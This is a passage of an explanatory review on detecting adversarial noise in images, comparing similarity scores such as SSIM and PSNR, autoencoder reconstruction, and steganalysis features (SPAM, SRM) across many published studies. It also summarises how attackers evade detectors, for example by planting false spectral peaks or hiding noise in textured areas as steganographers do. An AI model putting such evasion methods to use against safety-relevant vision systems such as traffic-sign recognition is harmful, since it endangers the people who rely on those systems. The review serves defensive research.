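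Quiring and colleagues suspect that an integer overflow caused the earlier finding. An overflow happens when a number is too large for the space a program reserves for it. Pixel values usually occupy 8 bits, which hold only 0 to 255, and after 255 the count starts again at 0. If a program squares a difference of 16 in 8-bit arithmetic, it gets 0 instead of 256. Large errors then look small, so attacks resemble harmless images. The MSE values in *Decamouflage* run into the thousands, which 8-bit squares could not produce, so the error presumably affected only the PSNR calculation.

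### What an informed attacker can do

An image-scaling attack changes pixels in a regular grid, which produces peaks at predictable places in the frequency spectrum. Quiring and colleagues built two detectors that look for these peaks. Both detectors were more accurate than every similarity score, with accuracies of 100% and 99.90% when the attack replaced the whole picture, and 80.98% and 89.81% when it replaced a small area.

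The detectors did much worse against an attacker who knew which check was in use. Quiring and colleagues added false peaks to the spectrum, away from the expected places. This lowered the stronger detector's accuracy to 61.88% on whole-picture attacks, while 99.32% of the attack images still had the intended effect on the classifier. Weakening the real peaks also worked against the other detector, although it spoiled more of the attacks.

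An attacker has fewer ways to evade a check that shrinks the image and enlarges it again. Enlarging uses every pixel of the small image, usually several times, so the attacker cannot hide anything in ignored pixels. If the small image shows a wolf, the enlarged image must show one too. To get past the median filter, the attacker would have to change the neighbouring pixels as well, and people would then notice.

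This is a good argument, but Quiring and colleagues ran no new attacks on the similarity checks. They based their claims about shrinking and enlarging on how the algorithms work, which they confirmed in three software libraries, and their claims about the filters on earlier tests. They also concede that an attacker might get past the patch method by spreading a trigger over several patches. They recommend using frequency and similarity checks together.

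Another of their experiments suggests a weakness when the small image is a blend of 30% target and 70% source. The median filter with SSIM still had an accuracy of 93.47%, but the accuracy of PSNR after shrinking and enlarging dropped from 98.54% to 60% or less. Blending at 30% cuts the difference at each pixel to 0.3 of its former size, and the MSE to 0.09 of its former value. An attack with an MSE of 5,000 would then have an MSE of 450, which is not unusual for a harmless picture. However, a wolf this faint might not fool the classifier.

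### References for ordinary adversarial noise

Image-scaling attacks are easy to detect by comparing an image with a processed copy of itself because they contain a second picture, which ordinary adversarial noise lacks. FGSM noise with ε = 4 has an MSE of about 16. Even if shrinking and enlarging the image removed all of this noise, the MSE between the image and its copy would rise only from about 219, the average for harmless images in *Decamouflage*, to about 235. That increase is too small to detect, since the harmless images in that test had a standard deviation of 218. The selective median filter has a further problem because ordinary noise also changes the neighbouring pixels the filter relies on.

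A better reference would reproduce clean images more exactly and still leave out the noise. Many researchers have tried to make one with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short description and rebuilds the image from it. The defender trains it only on clean images, hoping it will learn to rebuild them well but fail to reproduce adversarial noise.

MagNet, an early detector of this kind, measures how far the rebuilt image is from the input. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that MagNet caught all FGSM images with ε = 32 but only 3% of those with ε = 16. If ε is in grey levels, halving it cuts the MSE of the noise from about 1,024 to about 256, and MagNet's threshold may have been between the two. *VoteAlign* limits its attacks to 3 grey levels, which gives an MSE of at most 9.

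Liu and colleagues concluded that strong and faint noise need different tests, and built a detector that uses one small autoencoder for both. The first test measures the mean squared error between the suspect image and its rebuilt version, which catches strong noise. The second compares the classifier's outputs for the two images. Rebuilding may remove faint noise without changing the picture much, and the classifier may then return the correct label.

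On CIFAR-10 they measure the distance between the two answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to a label for the suspect image, q is the probability for the rebuilt image, and the sum runs over all labels. If the classifier gives two labels probabilities of 90% and 10% before rebuilding and 85% and 15% after, the divergence is about 0.01. If the probabilities after rebuilding are instead 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.15. The probabilities can change this much even when the pixels change very little.

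Liu and colleagues then pass the two numbers for each image to an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits a set of points at random and treats those it separates after a few splits as outliers. They train the forest only on harmless images, so it doesn't depend on a particular attack.

An autoencoder also reconstructs harmless images poorly when they are unfamiliar. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* warns that a new device or a change in the environment can produce large reconstruction errors that look like attacks, and that repeated reconstruction takes too much computing power for small sensors. Attackers can also manipulate the error directly, as *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found for detectors of AI-generated images.

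### SSIM as a training goal for repairing traffic signs

*SSIM-Based Autoencoder Modeling to Defeat Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2024) combines SSIM with an autoencoder to repair images. The system reconstructs every picture from a car's camera, without setting a threshold or flagging any picture as suspect, and passes the result to an object detector, which finds and names the signs.

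Lee and colleagues paste adversarial patches onto pictures of traffic signs and train the autoencoder to recover the clean versions. They add 1 − SSIM to the usual measure of error, so the autoencoder has to preserve structure as well as pixel values. A second program keeps improving the patches during training, so the autoencoder learns to repair stronger attacks.

Lee and colleagues tested two object detectors on three sets of traffic-sign pictures and reported mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections. In the worst case for YOLOv8, one of the detectors, a patch lowered the score from 98.88% to 26.55%, and the repair raised it to 91.56%. An autoencoder trained with MSE alone reached 63.54% on the same attack. SSIM may not account for all of the difference, because Lee and colleagues' version was also trained against improving patches.

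They write that the repair causes no meaningful loss on pictures without a patch. This is true of YOLOv8, but the score of the other object detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 96.05% to 88.60% on such pictures in one of the three sets.

A defender could in principle turn this system into a detector by comparing each picture with its repaired version, but the repair would have to be very accurate. The patched faces that Sayyafzadeh and colleagues tested had SSIM scores of about 0.94 to 0.96 against the originals. Harmless pictures in *Decamouflage* averaged only 0.91 against copies that had been shrunk and enlarged again. If the repaired versions were no more accurate than those copies, many harmless pictures would look more suspicious than a patched face.

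Other recent systems do use autoencoders to find attacks. *OD-SHIELD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses one to detect and remove unusual regions that may be patches. *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification* applies autoencoders to FGSM and multi-step noise on the same German traffic signs that Khalid and colleagues used, and reports good detection even of faint noise. Repairing the signs restored only part of the lost accuracy.

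### A direct test of SSIM on medical scans

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tested SSIM on magnetic resonance scans, using a reference made from the suspect image itself. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, and software turns them into a picture. Neural networks can do this from incomplete data, which shortens the scan, but they sometimes produce details that are not there. Buğday and colleagues used a multi-step variant of FGSM to find tiny changes to the raw data that made a network add a short white line to the middle of the picture.

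This attack changes a picture instead of a label, but the defender still has a suspect input and no clean copy. Buğday and colleagues therefore made a second picture from the same raw data with total variation reconstruction, an older mathematical method that they expected to resist the attack. They compared the two pictures using SSIM, PSNR and a normalised pixel error. If attacked scans had scored lower than clean ones, a simple threshold would have been enough to detect the attack.

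In tests of this comparison on knee and brain scans with two networks, the scores of attacked and clean scans overlapped almost completely, even though the attack was not designed to keep the scores normal. One network's brain scans had an unusual cluster of SSIM values near 0.1, but the overlap was still too large for reliable detection.

The attack often did considerable damage. The average SSIM between the network's pictures before and after the attack ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, depending on the network and the type of scan. SSIM could therefore show the change when the clean picture was the reference, but not when the substitute was. This is probably because the older method and the network produce different pictures even from a clean scan, and that difference hides the effect of the attack.

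### Comparing pixels, features or answers

Most other recent detectors use the model's internal features or its outputs. *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (2025) describes three earlier ones. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours or smooths the image, and checks how much the classifier's probabilities change. The detection filter does something similar but checks only whether the label changes. ContraNet generates a new picture from the features the classifier extracted, and uses a trained network to check whether the new picture matches the suspect image. If the classifier has mistaken a sheep for a wolf, the new picture should look more like a wolf.

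The 2025 paper's own method compares the suspect image with a random training image that the classifier gives the same label, rather than with a processed copy of itself. It compares the two images' features, which are the values in the network's last layers before the output. An adversarial image should keep some features of its true class, and so match the training image less closely than a clean image would.

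*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) covers one part of the suspect image after another and calculates a score from how the classifier's predictions change. The predicted label changes more easily for adversarial images, so high scores are suspicious. In *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove noise from product photographs and train a network to place the denoised images near clean ones and far from adversarial ones in its feature space.

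| Detector | Reference | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Shrunken and enlarged copy, or filtered copy | Pixels, by MSE or SSIM |
| Quiring and colleagues | The same, or a copy with repaired pixels | Pixels, by PSNR or SSIM |
| Buğday and colleagues | Second picture from the same scan | Pixels, by SSIM, PSNR or normalised error |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy rebuilt by an autoencoder | Pixels, by MSE, and the classifier's answers |
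| Feature squeezing | Copy with fewer colours or less detail | The classifier's answers |
| ContraNet | Picture generated from the classifier's features | Pictures, by a trained network |
| *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* | Training picture with the same label | Features |
| *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* | Copies with one part covered | The classifier's answers |

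Comparing the classifier's answers for the two images has a clear advantage over comparing their pixels when the noise is faint. A successful attack must change the classifier's answer, however little it changes the pixels, and if the processing removes the noise, the answer should change back. Strong noise may survive the processing and leave the wrong answer in place, which is why feature squeezing does worse against stronger attacks. Pixel comparisons do worse when the noise is faint, and this may be why none of the other detectors from 2025 and 2026 described here puts a threshold on the SSIM between a suspect image and a processed copy, as Buğday and colleagues tried to do.

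## The view that correlation between neighbouring pixels reveals the noise

Another group of detectors looks for faint noise in the pixels, without a reference image. In a photograph, a pixel usually has nearly the same value as the pixels next to it, and the small differences between neighbours follow regular patterns. Noise added later disturbs these patterns.

The idea comes from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images by steganography. In a common scheme called LSB matching, a pixel carries one bit of the message by being even or odd. If the pixel has the wrong value for its bit, the program adds or subtracts 1 at random. A message of half a bit per pixel changes about a quarter of the pixels, which gives an MSE of about 0.25, compared with about 1 for FGSM noise with ε = 1. Steganalysts therefore routinely look for changes fainter than most adversarial noise. Goodfellow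 and colleagues had already called adversarial examples "a sort of accidental steganography".

*Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* (Pevný, Bas and Fridrich, 2010) explains why added noise leaves traces. A camera's sensor produces noise that is largely independent from pixel to pixel. The camera then mixes neighbouring pixels when it fills in missing colours, reduces noise and filters the picture. The noise that remains in the finished photograph is therefore correlated between neighbouring pixels, while the noise from a hidden message is not. This difference is less certain for adversarial noise, which may have patterns of its own because the attacker calculates it from the picture and the network.

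### What the SPAM features count

Pevný's method, the subtractive pixel adjacency model (SPAM), turns an image into 686 numbers. It begins by subtracting from each pixel the one to its right:

D_j = I_j − I_(j+1)

Here I_j is the value of pixel j in a row. In about 10,700 greyscale photographs, Pevný and colleagues found that the size of the difference between neighbouring pixels hardly depended on how bright the pixels were. They could therefore work with the 511 possible differences instead of the 65,536 possible pairs of pixel values. They cut the number further by counting only differences from −3 to 3, which are by far the most common.

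The next step is to estimate how often one difference follows two others:

M(x, y, z) = probability that D_(j+2) = x, given that D_(j+1) = y and D_j = z

Each of x, y and z can take seven values, so there are 7 · 7 · 7 = 343 probabilities. SPAM calculates them in eight directions across the image. It averages the four horizontal and vertical directions into one set of 343 and the four diagonal directions into another, for a total of 686.

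A learning algorithm then uses these numbers from thousands of clean and altered images to find a rule that separates the two groups. SPAM therefore needs examples of the alteration, whereas a defender can set a similarity threshold from harmless images alone. In tests on LSB matching, SPAM made the fewest errors on all four collections of images, and the next-best method made about three times as many.

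A row of eight pixels from a smooth area shows what the features respond to. Suppose an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 1.

| Row | Pixel values | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100, 101, 101, 102, 103, 103, 104, 105 | −1, 0, −1, −1, 0, −1, −1 |
| With noise | 101, 100, 102, 101, 104, 102, 105, 104 | 1, −2, 1, −3, 2, −3, 1 |

The clean row gets steadily brighter, and every difference is 0 or −1. In the noisy row, the differences change sign at every step. Runs such as 1, −2, 1 have replaced runs such as −1, 0, −1. Over a whole image, this changes many of the 343 probabilities.

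The pattern of the noise matters as well as its strength. If the attacker had added 1 to all eight pixels, no difference would have changed. SPAM can detect noise only where neighbouring pixels change by different amounts.

### Why a single correlation coefficient misses this

The correlation coefficient in *TrISec* compares two images. A defender without a reference image could instead calculate the correlation between a picture and the same picture shifted by one pixel, which measures how alike neighbouring pixels are, but faint noise barely changes this number. Suppose the correlation is 0.98 for a clean photograph whose pixels have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels. Independent noise of plus or minus 1 adds 1 to the variance of 2,500 and nothing to the covariance between neighbours, so the correlation falls to 0.98 · 2,500 / 2,501 ≈ 0.9796. The correlation varies much more than that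 from one ordinary photograph to another.

Subtracting neighbouring pixels helps because it removes most of the picture, including the large variation between a dark road and a bright sky. In smooth areas, the remaining differences are often only one or two grey levels, and noise of plus or minus 1 can change such a difference by as much as 2. SPAM also records how the differences follow one another, which a single average would lose.

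*Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (Gao, 2021) found that the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels was clearly larger in adversarial images than in the originals. But its detector uses a more detailed description of the noise, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM).

The SRM, which Fridrich and Kodovský published in 2012, extends the same idea. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours with many different filters, then counts how often each combination of four neighbouring prediction errors occurs. This produces 34,671 features, about fifty times as many as SPAM, and they take much longer to compute.

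### A test on handwritten digits

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, used a much simpler detector than SPAM. It predicts each pixel's value as half the sum of its four side neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four corner neighbours. The prediction is exactly right in areas where brightness is constant or changes evenly. The detector averages the prediction errors over the image, giving less weight to busy areas, where prediction is harder. In the printed formula the errors keep their signs, so positive and negative errors partly cancel.

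The images were small handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, and the detector flagged no clean image in their tests. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step relative of FGSM, to attack an ordinary network and a hardened one that its developers had retrained on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3. The table shows the share of attack images that the detector caught, with ε as a fraction of the range from black to white.

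| ε | Ordinary network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Attacks on the hardened network were much harder to detect at the same ε. Schöttle and colleagues found that the noise changed neighbouring pixels more evenly, so each pixel stayed closer to its prediction. Adding 1 to every pixel in the row above has the same effect.

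They propose using the detector and the hardened network together, because the network handles weak noise and the detector catches strong noise. When the hardened network classified only the images that the detector passed, the combined accuracy never fell below 96% at any ε. With the ordinary network, it never fell below 50%. They also write that the detector separates clean and attacked images perfectly for the hardened network once ε exceeds 0.31, but they report a detection rate of only 13.7% at 0.33.

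Similar results are unlikely on photographs, because MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, where almost any noise stands out. The noise is also much stronger, since an ε of 0.10 is about 26 grey levels and *VoteAlign* allows only 3.

### A test on photographs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Based on Steganalysis*, applied SPAM and the SRM to photographs with much fainter noise. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who built the autoencoder detector with two tests.) They took 40,000 ImageNet pictures and made an adversarial version of each to fool VGG-16, a version of VGGNet. They used 25,000 pictures for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

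Two of their four attacks were FGSM and its multi-step version, with ε from 2 to 8 grey levels. The other two search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest point where the label changes. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the noise together with a penalty that applies while the classifier still gives the right answer.

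Liu and colleagues also built an enhanced version of each set of features. For FGSM, the defender runs trial attacks on the suspect image, aimed at 100 randomly chosen labels, and records which pixels have the largest gradients. A real attacker would be most likely to change these pixels, so the enhanced features give them more weight. The map of likely changes is nearly the same for a clean image and its adversarial version, so the defender doesn't need the clean one.

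The table shows the share of attack images that each detector caught, followed by its false positive rate.

| Attack | SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 97.1% / 2.9% | 99.0% / 1.1% | 99.4% / 0.7% |
| Multi-step FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.1% / 6.0% | 97.0% / 3.3% | 97.2% / 2.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% |
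| C&W | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% |

These are very good results for noise of 2 grey levels, which a pixel comparison with a processed copy would miss. Weakening the FGSM noise from ε = 8 to ε = 2 cuts the MSE to a sixteenth but lowers SPAM's detection rate by less than three percentage points.

False positives matter more with C&W noise, which is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues trained the detectors to make as few errors as possible when half of the images are attacks. If only 10 out of 10,000 images were attacks, the enhanced SRM would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 770 harmless images.

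The choice of images may also have helped. The clean images were JPEG files, and Pevný and colleagues had found hidden messages easier to detect in compressed photographs, which are smoother, than in grainy scans of film. Liu and colleagues report that their method does not work very well on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so most of the 686 SPAM probabilities would be estimated from a handful of pixels or none.

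### Attacks missing from the training data

Liu and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same kind of attack, but a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. In an earlier experiment with targeted attacks, they varied only the strength of the noise, ε. Detectors trained on a small ε worked reasonably well on a larger one, but training on a large ε and testing on a smaller one did not work very well.

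*Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) tested the SRM on a wider range of attacks, using ImageNet and Caltech-256. When the training and test images came from different attacks, many accuracies were close to chance. Even when the training data included the attack being tested, the SRM detected some of the newer attacks poorly. The table gives ImageNet accuracies for the SRM and PACA, the paper's own detector.

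| Attack | SRM | PACA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| C&W | 87.2% | 96.1% |
| EAD | 74.8% | 89.2% |
| DDN | 65.6% | 91.5% |
| SparseFool | 53.4% | 98.3% |

PGD changed pixels by up to about 8 grey levels in this test, while EAD and DDN look for the smallest change that works. When such an attack pushes an image only just past the point where the label changes, the classifier tends to give the wrong label with low confidence. To use this, one of PACA's two networks examines a gradient calculated from the classifier's confidence in its answer, while the other examines the pixels. Removing the pixel network hardly changed PACA's accuracy on DDN, which fell from 91.5% to 91.1%, but reduced its accuracy on C&W from 96.1% to 68.5%.

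SPAM detectors are also less accurate on unfamiliar photographs. Pevný and colleagues trained detectors on three of their four collections and tested them on the fourth. These detectors were much less accurate than those trained and tested on the same collection. Training on pictures from all four restored much of the accuracy, so a defender should probably train on as varied a set of photographs as possible.

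### An attacker who hides the noise like a message

Liu and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker could not directly design noise against their detector. Attackers usually follow the gradient of whatever they want to fool, and this detector is a set of counts followed by a committee of simple classifiers, not a neural network. In the abstract of the 2019 conference version, *Detection Based Defense Against Adversarial Examples From the Steganalysis Point of View*, they claimed only that such attacks are hard.

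But an attacker can evade this kind of detector without its gradient, by using methods that steganographers have developed over years. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) tests both steganalysis for detecting adversarial images and steganography for hiding them from detectors. Bas also helped design SPAM.

Bonnet and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM images and allowed a false positive rate of 5%. The SRM caught most of the attacks but missed far more than Liu and colleagues had reported. Bonnet and colleagues say they could not reproduce those results, and suggest that their own attacks may have been finer or that rounding made the difference. Many attacks produce fractional pixel values, which an image file can't store, and Bonnet and colleagues rounded theirs in a way that kept the noise both small and effective. A neural network designed for steganalysis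 did much better than the SRM, catching more than nine in ten attacks.

Their detectors also worked on attacks absent from the training data, including C&W and DDN. This is surprising, because the FGSM noise in the training images was much stronger than the C&W noise, and Liu and colleagues had found that detectors trained on strong noise did not detect weaker noise very well. The result also seems to contradict the near-chance results in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*. That paper's tests included attacks such as SparseFool, which concentrates its changes in a few pixels, and this may explain part of the difference.

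As attackers, Bonnet and colleagues hid adversarial noise the way a steganographer hides a message. Changes are harder to detect in textured areas than in smooth ones, so a steganographer estimates how detectable a change to each pixel would be and prefers the least detectable changes. Bonnet and colleagues adjusted finished adversarial images on the same principle, while making sure that the images still fooled the classifier. Their most effective version also made neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction, which disturbed the differences between those pixels less.

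Detection rates fell sharply. Against the most effective version, a colour variant of the SRM detected almost none of the images, and the neural network missed more than half. These images contained more noise than before, although people still could not see it. Their MSE from the originals would therefore have been a stronger sign of tampering, even though the detectors based on neighbouring pixels caught fewer of them.

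Bonnet and colleagues conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender. However, they did not retrain their detectors on the better-hidden noise, and leave that for later work. Retraining might help the detectors catch more of it. In their follow-up, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, they reach a similar conclusion using detectors from image forensics, the study of whether someone has manipulated a picture.

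### Newer uses of the same statistics

Steganalysts have largely moved from hand-made features to neural networks that learn their own filters, as *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes, but the older features are still in use. Lorch (2023) mentions a detector of manipulated images that uses SPAM features as a defence against adversarial examples. *S^2F-Net* (2026) uses 30 fixed filters from the SRM as one stage of a detector of AI-generated images.

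*On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) tested the SRM on neural networks that hide one picture inside another. A standard classifier using the SRM's features detected all but one of the hiding methods with over 99% accuracy, and the remaining one with 80%. However, a hidden picture is a much larger message than those SPAM was used to detect, and the networks that hide it don't have to fool an image classifier.

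*Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) describes a test closer to adversarial noise. The attacks in this test made a super-resolver, a network that enlarges a picture and fills in detail, produce adversarial output. The detector uses features of the picture's frequency spectrum rather than SPAM or the SRM, but the two approaches are related because the power spectrum contains the same information as the correlations between pixels at every distance.

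The detector was trained on two of three types of super-resolver and tested on the third, with each type held out in turn. Its accuracy was 96.6% on one held-out type, 86.4% on another and 50% on the last, where it caught none of the attacks.

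## The view that similarity scores measure visibility, not attack

Correlation and SSIM require two images, whereas detectors based on neighbouring pixels need only the suspect image. Critics of similarity checks object that a classifier normally receives an image without its original, so there is nothing to compare it with. They also object that the scores measure how much an image has changed, or at best how visible the change is. Neither formula includes anything about the classifier, so a score can't show whether the change affects the classifier's output.

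### When the defender has the exact original

A defender who has the original file can compare it with the suspect file byte by byte and doesn't need SSIM. A cryptographic hash does the same job with less storage. It reduces a file to a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256, and two different files practically never share one. If an attacker changes one pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image by one grey level, the MSE is 1 / 50,176, or about 0.00002. The image would pass any usable SSIM threshold, but its hash would be completely different.

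A cryptographic hash would have caught all 500 attacked faces that Sayyafzadeh and colleagues detected with SSIM. It would also have caught any fainter attack that scored above their limit, without flagging any intact file. Unlike a hash, SSIM shows how large the change is and which windows it affects.

### When the defender has only a close copy

A similarity score is more useful when harmless copies of a picture also differ from the reference, because a hash would flag them all. Suppose a news agency wants to check copies of its photograph that websites have recompressed as JPEGs. If recompression causes an MSE of 10 and an attacker adds unrelated noise of 3 grey levels, the MSE rises to about 19 and the PSNR falls from 38.1 to 35.3 dB. The agency can detect the attack from that change if all harmless copies have an MSE near 10, but not if some reach 20.

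A picture from a second camera is a worse reference because it won't line up exactly with the first. In the earlier example, shifting a photograph by one pixel lowered its correlation with the original to 0.98, while noise with ε = 4 lowers it only to about 0.997. A one-pixel misalignment therefore lowers the correlation about six times as much as the attack does. Software can align the pictures, but two cameras see nearby objects from slightly different angles, so no single shift fits the whole scene.

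Adjacent video frames have a similar problem when the camera moves. A car driving at 50 km/h travels about 46 cm between frames at 30 frames per second, so a sign 10 metres ahead looks about 5% larger in the second frame. That can easily move the sign's edges by a pixel or more. A fixed security camera is a better candidate because most of the scene stays still.

Comparing two pictures can be useful even if neither is trustworthy, because a car can at least detect that they disagree. The comparison fails if the attacker changes both pictures in the same way. For example, a printed patch on a road sign appears in every frame from both cameras.

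Defenders can reply that some systems do have a reference image. Khalid and colleagues refer to systems with correlation and SSIM checks but don't name one. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) gives a more concrete example, a copyright protection service that compares uploaded pictures with protected ones. The service has the originals and must expect recompressed copies, so a similarity score suits it better than a hash. But it looks for high scores, which the attacker tries to lower. Defenders without an original can make a reference from the suspect image, although this has worked poorly against faint noise.

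### High scores as a sign of a good attack

Attack designers use the same scores to show how well they hide the noise. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists SSIM and PSNR among the usual measures of imperceptibility, and *DASH* (2025) uses SSIM to limit its noise. In *TrISec*, Khalid and colleagues report a final correlation of about 1 and an SSIM of 0.999, while the network misread a stop sign with almost 95% confidence. A check based on these scores would therefore mostly catch attackers who made no effort to keep them high. Only a nearly exact reference would expose an attack with an SSIM of 0.999, since even harmless images in *Decamouflage* averaged 0.91 against their shrunk and enlarged copies.

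A high SSIM doesn't guarantee that people will miss the noise, either. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* compares two versions of an attack on a detector of AI-generated images. At the same noise setting, both pushed the detector below chance and had an SSIM of about 0.96. But their LPIPS scores were about 0.24 and 0.38. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from two images, and a higher score means the images are less similar. The paper describes the version with the higher score as more apparent.

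Colour changes can lower SSIM even when they are hard to see. *Anti-I2V* (2026) adds noise to personal photographs to stop others from turning them into fake videos, and changes colours in a way meant to be hard for people to notice. Its images had the lowest SSIM of the six methods compared, 0.80 against 0.82 to 0.86 for the others, but the third-best LPIPS. The paper argues that SSIM and PSNR penalise colour changes that people hardly see, though it supports this with other computed scores rather than a test on people.

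Partly because of such disagreements, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality instead of one. *RAID* does not call its noise imperceptible even at the weakest setting, because a better SSIM score shows only that measured distortion is lower.

### The same noise on a different picture

An experiment by appliedAI, a German AI institute, separates the strength of the noise from its effect on the classifier. The researchers used PGD to attack a VGG network on photographs of ten kinds of objects, with ε at 0.05 of the full range, or about 13 grey levels. They then added the noise made for one photograph to another. The network misclassified 99% of the photographs when they had the noise made for them, but only 7% when they had noise made for a different photograph.

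Swapping noise patterns of the same strength leaves the MSE unchanged, apart from clipping, so a threshold on MSE can't separate the attack images from the others. LPIPS barely separated them with features from AlexNet, which was not the network under attack. With features from a VGG network, the attack images scored clearly higher. This suggests that a measure has to use the attacked model, or one much like it, to respond to the attack itself.

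A defender could answer that a photograph with someone else's adversarial noise has also been tampered with and should trigger an alarm. That is reasonable if the aim is to find altered files, but less helpful if harmless processing causes changes of the same size.

### Comparing twelve attacks by their scores

In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) asked whether attacks that change images by similar amounts are also equally successful and equally easy to detect. If so, researchers could test a defence on one attack from each group of similar attacks instead of on all of them.

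They ran 12 attacks with many settings on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, and made 22,200 adversarial images for each of two classifiers. For every image they calculated 12 measures of its distance from the original, including MSE, a spatial correlation coefficient and the universal quality index. They did not include SSIM, but the universal quality index is its forerunner and has the same formula with C1 and C2 set to zero. They then tested the images with two detectors, MagNet (which uses autoencoders) and feature squeezing, and set each to flag about 2% of harmless images.

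The table shows eight of the attacks. The Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks see only the label that the classifier returns.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Caught by MagNet | Caught by feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| BIM | 88% | 63% | 65% |
| PGD | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 97% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| C&W | 99% | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| EAD | 100% | 10% | 2.3% |
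| Boundary | 98% | 21.2% | 6.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 23% | 12% |

Some of these differences come from the settings. For example, the PGD runs allowed far stronger noise than the FGSM runs, so the detectors unsurprisingly caught nearly all of the PGD images.

Puccetti and colleagues first used a clustering algorithm to group the images by their 12 distances. It grouped FGSM, BIM and PGD together, as expected of three closely related attacks. On one classifier, it also grouped Boundary, HopSkipJump and EAD, for no clear mathematical reason. This second grouping was weaker on the other classifier.

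They then trained a model on the distances for one attack and used it to predict whether the detectors would catch images from another. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. On the first classifier, a model trained on Boundary scored 0.70 on HopSkipJump, and one trained on HopSkipJump scored 0.64 on Boundary. Most other pairs scored below 0.3. Predicting whether an attack would fool the classifier worked much better, but that task was easy because ten of the twelve attacks succeeded at least 88% of the time.

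Both detectors missed one of the team's sample images, an FGSM image with a universal quality index of 0.99 and a spatial correlation of 0.80, but caught another, a PGD image with nearly the same scores (0.99 and 0.77). The team concluded that researchers can't safely leave an attack out of a test just because its distances look similar to another attack's.

The study supports the critics only indirectly. It shows that distance scores poorly predict how two other detectors will behave, but it doesn't test a detector that uses the scores themselves. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels.

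### How well the scores match what people see

Similarity scores might measure visibility even if they don't measure attack. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. (This team is separate from the two led by a Liu in earlier sections.) They used 12 attacks on 400 photographs and kept the 10,586 adversarial images that fooled the classifier. Sixty observers rated these images, with 15 rating each one.

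The usual rating scale for image quality has five levels. Four describe visible damage, and all invisible noise falls into the fifth. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the scale, and measures designed around it, too coarse for faint adversarial noise. Their observers looked at the original and the altered image side by side for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they rated how annoying it was, from 0 to just under 80. If they saw none, they could open a map of the differences, amplified 5 to 20 times. The more amplification they needed to see anything, the higher the score, up to 100.

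The table shows the Pearson correlation between several measures and human ratings. LIVE is an older collection of pictures with ordinary damage such as blur.

| Measure | Ordinary damage (LIVE) | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.937 | 0.748 |
| PSNR | 0.865 | 0.879 |
| A2SM | 0.982 | 0.984 |

SSIM matched human ratings better than PSNR did on ordinary distortions, which Wang and colleagues designed it for, but worse on adversarial noise. The rating method may explain part of this, because observers judged the faintest noise from an amplified map of pixel differences, and PSNR is also calculated from pixel differences.

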